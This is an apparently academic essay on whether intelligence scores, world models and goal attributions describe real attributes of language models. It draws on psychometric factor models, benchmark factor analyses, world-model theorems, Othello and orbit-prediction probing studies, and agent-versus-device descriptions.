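In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) described how scores on different mental tests could rise together without a single underlying quantity of general intelligence. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and a greater variety of plants, the cause need not be a general lake factor, because the parts of an ecosystem can support one another. Mental abilities may also support one another. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies help the child use short-term memory better.

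In their model, each ability grows until it reaches a level set by its own resources and by the help it gets from the others. Suppose that vocabulary ($x_1$), arithmetic ($x_2$) and puzzle-solving ($x_3$) settle at these levels:

$$x_1 = K_1 + 0.26x_2 + 0.19x_3$$
$$x_2 = K_2 + 0.26x_1 + 0.14x_3$$
$$x_3 = K_3 + 0.19x_1 + 0.14x_2$$

Each $K$ is a person's resources for one ability, and the $K$s are uncorrelated across people. If the $K$s vary equally from person to person, the correlations between the three abilities are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, to two decimal places. Spearman's model gave the same correlations, but these equations contain no *g*.

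Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. The resources behind the abilities were unrelated, but each ability gave every other a small benefit of 0.05. The correlations between abilities were close to 0.5, and a model with a single general factor fitted the results well. In such a population, one person may score high because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they have no weak spots.

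The two models are exactly equivalent only in some cases, such as when all the loadings are equal. Some networks of abilities, such as one in which the benefits run in a circle, produce correlations that no factor model matches. The simulation shows that correlations like those in the example can't establish that *g* exists as a cause, though it doesn't show that human intelligence develops through such a network. An experiment might help distinguish between the models. If a teacher coaches young children only in vocabulary, the network model predicts that their arithmetic will improve too, whereas Spearman's model predicts that it will improve only if the coaching happens to raise *g*.

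The correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic scores is 0.56 on either account, so someone can predict arithmetic from vocabulary without knowing which account is right. A factor can therefore predict well even if it is not something in the head.

### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have begun to analyse language models in the same way, with models in place of people and benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers, in place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. Each benchmark might measure a separate, unrelated ability, which is a naive assumption behind many leaderboards, or one ability might explain everything the benchmarks have in common.

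Most studies have found something closer to a single ability. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor but preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76, and presented this partly as a criticism that the benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. Krakauer himself compared well-known models on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

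| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% | variance in scores |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% | all variance in scores |
| Kearns | large leaderboard sample | 19 tasks | 72% | only the variance the tasks share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% | all variance in scores |

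For comparison, Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for people. But the percentages in the table don't all measure the same thing. Krakauer's describes the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, including some that is specific to single tests. In the example of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, the general factor accounts for about 50% of the variance and the first principal component for about 66%, although both are calculated from the same data. Borsboom (2006) adds that a principal component can't cause the scores, because researchers calculate it from them.

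Several things besides a general ability could make models' scores rise and fall together. Later models are better at nearly everything because developers build them to be. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Developers also train their models on much of the same text and know which benchmarks people will use to judge them.

Size also matters. Kearns found that the number of adjustable values in a model's network accounted for about 47% of the variation in the largest factor. After Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation between tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the correlation still needs another explanation. A bigger network may also really be more capable, in which case size would help explain the ability.

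The number of factors depends partly on how researchers treat the scores. Two factors of similar importance, with 41% and 36–37% of the shared variance, replaced Kearns's dominant factor once the analysis allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This happened whether or not the analysis accounted for size. A claim that there is one general ability, or two, may therefore depend partly on the choice of curve.

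Krakauer also thinks the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers beginning to specialise. Each figure is based on seven models, so the change could easily be due to which models he had data for.

He also finds trade-offs beneath the general factor, because once he subtracts it, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces much of this effect. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to his general factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five such scores with equal spreads, the average correlation is −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs.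 Particular pairs may still be informative, since competition mathematics and advanced science stayed positively correlated at 0.59, which is hard to attribute to the subtraction.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a general factor, and links between particular benchmarks that the factor does not explain. Models that did better than expected on a test of common sense tended to do worse than expected on one that checks whether they repeat popular falsehoods, a difference that a single score does not show.

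### An index and a definition

The research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It expects a model to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability, and more on an easier one. Simple averages of benchmark scores are of little use for comparing models, because new models soon get nearly everything right on old benchmarks and old models often have no scores on new ones.

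According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the highest score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and then 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The scale has no natural zero, so these numbers don't mean Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

An operationalist would struggle to make sense of the index, because comparing models that took different tests requires assuming that the tests measure something in common. The index is realist in that modest sense. But it would work just as well if the common element were a combination of size, training data and developers' effort, and it is no evidence that a single mechanism inside the models produces the scores.

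*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities, each weighted 10%, comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy that psychologists built from factor analyses of human test scores. The hierarchy has *g* at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it.

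Although the resulting score comes from research on *g*, it works like socioeconomic status. It adds up ten results without assuming that they have a common cause. A system with full marks on seven abilities and none on the other three would score 70%, the same as a system that scored 70% on all ten, but the two would differ greatly in what they could be relied on to do. People who do well on one ability usually do well on the others, so a total loses less information about a person.

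The theory can also overlook basic abilities when researchers apply it to machines. Factor analysis can detect only what varies among the people tested. If every adult can do something, such as recognising that a cup is still there when a newspaper covers it, their scores won't differ and no factor will appear. A machine could lack that ability, and a list of abilities based on human differences might not include it.

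### From many models to one

All of these analyses compare models with one another, so what they imply about any single model is a separate question. Borsboom and colleagues raised the same problem about people. Their example was the remark that Einstein could not have discovered $E = mc^2$ without his extraordinary intelligence. The remark explains his discovery by something inside him, whereas *g* accounts for differences between people.

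They imagine Einstein working out what comes next in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence is not a separate step in it. We can say that Einstein answered more questions than John because he was more intelligent, without knowing how either of them did it.

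A general factor across people doesn't make it likely that each person's abilities have that structure. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which the number of factors varied from person to person, yet a model with one or two factors still fitted the population extremely well. The philosopher Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can't be a cause unless it is a cause within the individual. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credits this argument with making clear how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

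Similarly, even if one factor explained 90% of the differences among all language models, GPT-6 Astra might answer history questions and programming questions by entirely separate means.

Researchers can investigate this more easily in machines than in people. To apply their models to an individual, psychologists have had to imagine giving one person the same item repeatedly and brainwashing them between attempts to remove the memory of earlier ones. With a language model, a tester only has to start a new conversation. Repetition alone won't reveal a general ability, because the network and its ability stay the same. But researchers can change the network, for example by disabling small parts of it. If its scores in many subjects dropped together whichever part they disabled, that would suggest shared machinery, or at least parts that depend closely on one another. If different parts affected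 different subjects, the general factor would describe how models differ, not how this one works.

### Which system earned the score

A single score may also reflect more than the model. ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of tests that began with Chollet's, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

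A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model information about the environment, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier record the model can see. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing that record. ARC Prize uses results from the Standard harness to compare models, because that harness doesn't favour any one company.

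The network was the same both times, so it can't explain the gap of 37 percentage points. That doesn't mean the harness solved the other 37% by itself. Asking how much of the 99.9% belongs to the model is a little like asking how much of a rectangle's area belongs to its width. We can say how the area changes with the width if the height stays fixed, and ARC Prize can similarly compare models by running them all in the Standard harness. The higher score measures what the model and the other harness can achieve together.

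Krakauer would credit the whole system. He says that testing a model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. The comparison is fair if the tools only help the model keep track of its own discoveries, as a blank notebook would. If they also supply knowledge about the tasks, such as solutions to similar puzzles, some of the credit should go to whoever provided that knowledge. Chollet's definition would discount such knowledge, whereas Legg and Hutter's would count everything that helps the agent choose its actions.

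Testers could learn more by running several models on several harnesses. If one harness raised every model's score by a similar amount, it would be supplying something they all lack. If it helped only Astra, the gain would depend on how well Astra and that harness work together. In either case, "the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra" has no definite score until someone specifies which system they mean.

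### What would make a score evidence of a real attribute

Our evidence that a thermometer measures something real goes beyond the usefulness of its readings. We know how heat makes the liquid expand, and this process produces every reading. An intelligence score would have comparable support if researchers could identify what differs between high-scoring and low-scoring systems, explain how that difference leads to correct answers, and correctly predict the effects of changing it. In List's terms, this would be a difference-making cause.

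The cause need not be one part or one quantity. Van der Maas and colleagues' network is also a causal account, and if machines worked this way, their scores would reflect the state of a network of abilities. Borsboom and colleagues point to research in which many distinct mental processes produce a single factor. A score could therefore measure something real even if the machine had no separate intelligence module.

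A score should also predict performance on new kinds of task. Kearns set aside each of the nineteen tasks in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other eighteen and used the estimates to predict results on the missing one. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's method and 1.47 for an existing one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predictions from model size alone had a much larger error, 3.56. This suggests that results on the other tasks contain information that model size doesn't.

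This was not a very demanding test of generality, however. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to work out how that task related to the estimated capabilities, and then predicted only the highest 20%. The tasks also came from the same collection. A more demanding test would be to rank models by their general factor, publish the ranking, and then try the models on a kind of problem that no developer had seen. If the ranking predicted the results better than one based on size and release date, the factor would reflect something about the models beyond those two facts. A supporter of Dennett could reasonably call that a real attribute of the models. Cummins would still want a causal account, because he wants to know what is represented inside a machine before he credits it with a belief.

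## Whether capable behaviour requires an inner model of the world

If success at many tasks required an inner model of the world, people could infer from a machine's success that it had such a model, without looking inside. Legg and Hutter judge agents by what they achieve, and Block judges them partly by how they achieve it, so the two approaches would then usually give the same verdict on actual machines. They would still differ on imaginary ones, such as Block's lookup table.

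An animal or machine can succeed at a few tasks without an inner model of the world. A century ago, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. Asked for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times, but he was watching for small signals his handler gave without meaning to. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses the horse to explain why good answers alone shouldn't convince us that a language model is intelligent. When a child or a crow solves a problem, we also have evidence that its brain resembles an adult human's in relevant ways. We lack that evidence for language models, so he thinks researchers should study their inner workings.

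The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that even general intelligence could do without inner models. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot can check whether a door is open by looking at it, so it doesn't need to store a description of the door.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to a system's state in order to keep some outcome steady, where steadier means lower in entropy.

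Suppose a caretaker tosses a coin on cold days to set the heating to high or low. The room will be warm on half of those days and cool on the others, so its temperature on cold days has an entropy of 1 bit. If the caretaker always chooses the same setting on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. Choosing at random between responses to the same state never makes the outcome steadier, so at least one of the best possible regulators always responds to the same state in the same way.

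According to Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, this is all that the theorem technically establishes, and the slogan goes well beyond it. The supposed model is just the rule that pairs each state with a response, and that rule may be trivial. For example, if a cellar floods unless its drain is open, the best policy is to leave the drain open whatever the weather, and by the theorem's standard someone who does this has a model of the weather.

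### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something closer to the slogan. When an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with some probability $P$. They define a world model as a set of estimates $\hat{P}$ of these probabilities, each within some limit of error. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

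- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state, and it always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and the same history.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
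- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

They assume nothing about how the agent works or how anyone trained it. They proved that an observer who sees only its choices can estimate every probability with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with a probability of 0.7, and we want to discover this from the robot's choices. We tell it to switch on a red or a green light and then push the door ten times. If it chose red, it succeeds if the door opens at most six times, and if it chose green, it succeeds if the door opens more often than that. The door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent will choose green. If we raise the limit from six to seven, red has a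 62% chance of success and the agent will switch to it. A perfect agent switches at that point only if the probability of the door opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, we could narrow this range to a width of about 0.01.

An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet when the two bets have similar chances of winning. But in a long series of pushes, one of the bets is almost certain to lose unless the limit is close to the average. Even a poor agent therefore has to choose correctly most of the time. The table gives the largest possible error when the true probability is 0.5.

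| Depth of goals ($n$) | Agent's success, compared with the best possible | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 51 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 51 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 1% | 0.10 |

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand tries and $n$ is 51, the error can be as large as 0.006, six times the true probability. An agent can therefore be quite good at achieving its goals and still know little about rare accidents.

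An agent that cares only about the next step needs no world model in this sense. To choose between two levers, it has to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could pursue deeper goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error in the recovered models still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the formula would suggest.

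### What the theorem leaves open

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose partly at random. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the extension makes the theorem more relevant to them. But the theorem applies to a randomising agent only if it does better than half as well as the best possible agent, because a robot in the door example that chose its light by tossing a coin would win half its bets without knowing anything about the door.

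Even with this extension, the theorem is difficult to apply to a language model. It concerns a fixed environment with a finite number of states, and someone would first have to show that the model succeeds at long sequences of goals in such an environment.

A more basic limit is that the theorem shows only that an agent "contains" a world model in a weak sense. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem allows the policy to be a huge table of what to do for each goal and history. An observer could work out the door's probability from the table's entries, but the table would be no more intelligent than Block's.

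No real agent could store a separate response to every goal. With ten possible steps, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps, and each set of these sequences defines an either-or goal, so there are about $10^{301}$ goals. As with Block's table, though, only a limit on size rules out such an agent, and the theorem sets no such limit.

### Coping with a changed world

An agent that can pursue many goals in a fixed world may still fail if the world changes. Richens and Everitt studied agents that adapt to such changes without further training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. Suppose the treatment lowers fever without curing the underlying infection. A doctor who knows only that fever and infection often occur together may decide that a patient without a fever is well. One who also knows that infection causes fever will realise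 that a normal temperature is weaker evidence of health after the treatment.

They proved that, in almost all environments that meet their conditions, anyone who knows an agent's best decisions after every change of a certain kind can reconstruct the causal relations among the factors that affect its success. As with the robot's bets, the observer looks for the point at which the agent's choice switches, but here the observer varies the mixture of changes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstruction has small errors and may omit weak causes.

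The proof's conditions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant factor, although it is told what has changed. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to a diagnosis but not to a move in chess.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The theorems concern idealised agents, so researchers have had to look inside actual networks to find out what they represent. The best-known experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a network on lists of moves without giving it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, not to win. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes the network as having eight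 layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square.

Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, and at its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) reports that the researchers then trained a network on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of possible games. When they tested it on ordinary games, including positions it could not have met in training, 99.98% of its moves were legal, which a table of stored games could not have achieved.

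The researchers also wanted to know whether the network kept track of the board. A common method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts the contents of each square from the activity inside the network. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the board. But the list of moves already determines the board, so a network that merely copied the list would contain the same information. Success is stronger evidence that the network tracks the board when the probe is very simple, such as one that only takes weighted sums of the network's internal values, because such a probe can't work out the board from the moves itself.

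A network may carry information that it doesn't use. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but this doesn't help anyone find their way around the city.

The stronger test is to change the information and see whether the network's predictions change. In the Othello study, the researchers altered the network's internal activity to correspond to a different board. According to Richens and Everitt, the network's predictions changed to suit the new board, even when that board was outside the range of its training. If the network had not been using the information, the change should have made no difference. If the change had simply damaged the network, its predictions would have become worse instead of fitting the new board. In List's terms, the representation of the board looks like a difference-making cause of the predictions.

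Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence risks being circular, because expecting an agent to adjust sensibly when someone changes its representation already assumes that it has a causal model. The warning would apply to researchers who took the adjustment for granted, but the Othello researchers observed it in an experiment that could have turned out differently.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, although these findings come from decoding, which does not show whether the models use the information.

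### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network may use an inner model for the task it was trained on but benefit little from it on other tasks. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and others trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions included streets that don't exist. Detours also made the networks much less reliable.

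In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity. Kepler could predict where planets would go by fitting ellipses to their paths, without knowing the law that explains the ellipses and also applies to many other problems.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

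To find out what law the network was following, the researchers trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit the results. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three didn't include the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

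They found a similar pattern in Othello. They trained networks on moves, then adapted them to small data sets that gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they led to the same board, and should tend to treat them differently if they didn't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the kind of network used in language models scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A similar network that had skipped the training on moves scored 0.71 and 0.84.

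This is consistent with the original Othello study, in which the network used information about the board to predict legal moves. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a network can predict those moves without telling the boards apart. When Vafa and colleagues adapted a network to draw the whole board, it often made mistakes but still got the set of legal moves right, so it had recovered enough of the board for the task it was trained on.

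Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the trouble with orbits was how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and giving each interval its own token. The tokens initially carried no information about which intervals were close together, so the network had to learn this during training. Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly, which would make it hard to work out distances, let alone forces.

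The researchers gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network that could see the last 100 positions seemed to have learned Kepler's approach. Probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's size and shape, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. When the researchers restricted the network to the last two positions, probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse.

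There is a simple reason why two positions favour Newton. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{previous}} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. A network that predicts the next position well from the last two has therefore, in effect, found the acceleration. But the equation also makes the probe's success less impressive. Rearranging it gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, so a simple probe could roughly recover the force from a network that represented nothing but positions. Liu and colleagues did not change the supposed representation of force to see whether the predictions changed with it. They also used a single planet and a sun of constant mass, whereas the masses varied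 in the earlier study.

Their results suggest that asking whether a network has "a world model" is too crude. The network that fitted ellipses predicted the planets' motion more accurately than the one restricted to two positions. An ellipse describes an orbit well, but it doesn't help predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

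### Representation and stored answers

Yetman defends the claim that language models sometimes work by processing representations, and sets a higher standard for representation than machine-learning researchers usually do. An internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it allows the system to behave robustly towards the thing, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
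- The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk. A probe can show only that a state carries information, so researchers have to change the state or the circumstances to test the other conditions. The Othello network does well on these tests, at least when its task is to predict legal moves.

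Yetman also discusses a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick, who tested a language model trained on ordinary text. They gave it sixty colour names paired with their numerical screen codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired names and codes at random. Because the model could have memorised some real codes from the web, the researchers also changed all the pairings in a way that preserved the relations between the colours. The model did just as well, at 36%. It is hard to see how it could have memorised these new pairings, though its top three answers still did not include the right name nearly two-thirds of the time.

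A sceptic could reply that the model uses a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. Yetman imagines a translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares several pairs with "kitten", so the program translates it as *chaton*. Yetman answers that such a program still relies on representations, because it compares new words with stored features of old ones.

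That answer is fair, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it may sound. The program represents spelling, and it would probably also translate "kitchen" as the word for a young cat. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text, and whether their representations amount to beliefs or understanding.

### Whether Fodor or Block would be satisfied

Fodor wanted inner sentences whose parts the system can recombine, and whose form allows one thought to lead to another. The Othello network's representation does have parts, because it represents the contents of separate squares. A network that can represent a black disc on one square and a white disc on the next can presumably represent the reverse. Still, the representation is more like a map than a set of sentences. A map can show that a disc is on C4, but it has no obvious way to show that the disc is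 on either C4 or D5, or that White will lose the corner if Black moves there. These experiments therefore don't demonstrate the inner sentences Fodor wanted, although they don't rule them out in larger models.

Block required only some richness in the processing, not sentences. The experiments show that his objection to his own machine doesn't apply to the Othello network, which does more with a list of moves than find a matching entry. But he also suggested that richness might involve general principles of learning and problem solving, and similar networks showed little sign of these when Vafa and colleagues gave them new questions about the same boards. An ordinary Othello program keeps a perfect record of the board and uses it to choose every move, but few people would call it intelligent.

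## Whether beliefs and goals predict machines better than rival descriptions

Someone who supposes that an Othello program wants to win can predict its moves better than chance, but so can someone who has noticed that it takes a corner whenever it can. If predictive success makes a machine's goals real, or is the only reason to talk about them, we have to compare how well descriptions predict with and without goals.

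### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. A device description states directly how a system responds to its inputs, while an agent description states what the system is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The Go-playing network in DeepMind's AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is on the borderline, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

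The method starts by giving agents and devices equal odds. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent descriptions together gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for the devices, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible responses to each, so there are about $3 \times 10^{14}$ different devices. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. The table converts their results into bits, and a lower number means a better description.

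| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

One triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach a blue balloon, but it still counts as an agent because a device would have been very unlikely to get there at all. Another triangle followed the walls, and a simple rule about turning predicts its path much better than the description an onlooker might give, that it wants to avoid them.

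Whether something counts as an agent depends on which agent and device descriptions one compares. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that can switch. If they had allowed only agents with a single goal, the agent description would have needed 133 bits, and the device description would have been shorter. Giving the devices a longer memory might likewise make them the better description in some cases now classed as agents.

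The method also can't show that both descriptions are bad, because it only compares them with each other. For the random walk, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But listing the 100 moves, with four possibilities each, takes 200 bits, and both descriptions take more than that, so by Dennett's test neither captures a pattern.

It is also hard to say what counts as a device. "Work out the best move for winning at Go, and make it" turns inputs into outputs, so a programmer could write it as a device. With unlimited computing power, an agent description could therefore beat the best device description only by the fixed number of bits needed to encode that procedure. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This is sensible, but it makes agency depend partly on how much calculation an observer can do, and the researchers accept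 that their probability is subjective.

### Goals compared with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also began from Dennett's idea, but they compare the goal description with pure chance instead of a mechanical description. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis that it wants cheese makes no exact prediction until we say how reliably the mouse pursues it, so they allow any level of reliability $\beta$ and keep the one that predicts best. For a single decision among $k$ options, the score is

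$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta(d)$ is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the option the mouse chose. With natural logarithms, the best hypothesis averages −0.50 for this mouse and a coin toss averages −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score is lower when the goal is easier. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, even perfect performance scored lower, because more behaviours would have reached the target.

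Because the score compares a goal description only with chance, a high score doesn't show that the goal description is better than a mechanical one. A thermostat that never fails would get the maximum score for keeping the room at twenty degrees. Any system that always responds in the same way also gets the top score if we measure its goals by its own outputs, since we can always say that it wanted to produce those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. The goal has to concern something the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

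### A description that wins and then loses

Suppose a robot moves around a building and has four possible moves at each step. One description is that it is heading for its charger. This takes 10 bits to state and gives a probability of 0.8 to each move we observe. Another is a set of rules for which way the robot turns at each junction, which takes 40 bits and gives each observed move a probability of 0.9. After $n$ steps, the total lengths are

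$$\text{goal: } 10 + n\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.8} \approx 10 + 0.322n$$
$$\text{rules: } 40 + n\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} \approx 40 + 0.152n$$

The rules start 30 bits behind and gain about 0.17 bits at each step, so they overtake the goal after about 176 steps.

| Steps | Listing the moves | Goal | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 13.2 | 41.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 42.2 | 55.2 |
| 176 | 352 | 66.7 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 331.9 | 192.0 |

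Calling the goal "only" a useful description may mean that a better description exists. After 1,000 steps one does, but using the goal to describe the robot's moves still takes 1,668 fewer bits than listing them. By Dennett's standard, the pattern is as real as it was when the goal was the best description available. Concluding that the robot has no goal requires the further premise that only the best description states a fact. By that premise, water would stop being a fluid once physicists had a more accurate theory of its atoms.

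The word "only" may instead mean that the description is useful because of what we don't know. This reading is also partly right. An engineer who wrote the robot's rules already has the 40 bits and would predict better with them from the first step. The goal's early lead therefore depends on the outsider's ignorance as well as on what the robot does.

If the robot instead moves to a new building every 100 steps, it still heads for its charger, but the rules about junctions have to be rewritten each time. After ten buildings, the goal description takes 332 bits and the rules take 552. The goal description remains shorter however long the robot is observed, because it captures what stays the same when the surroundings change. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, may predict behaviour when circumstances change, though their measure doesn't test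 for this. For language models, then, how well talk of beliefs carries over to other conversations matters more than how well it fits one.

### Beliefs and dispositions in language models

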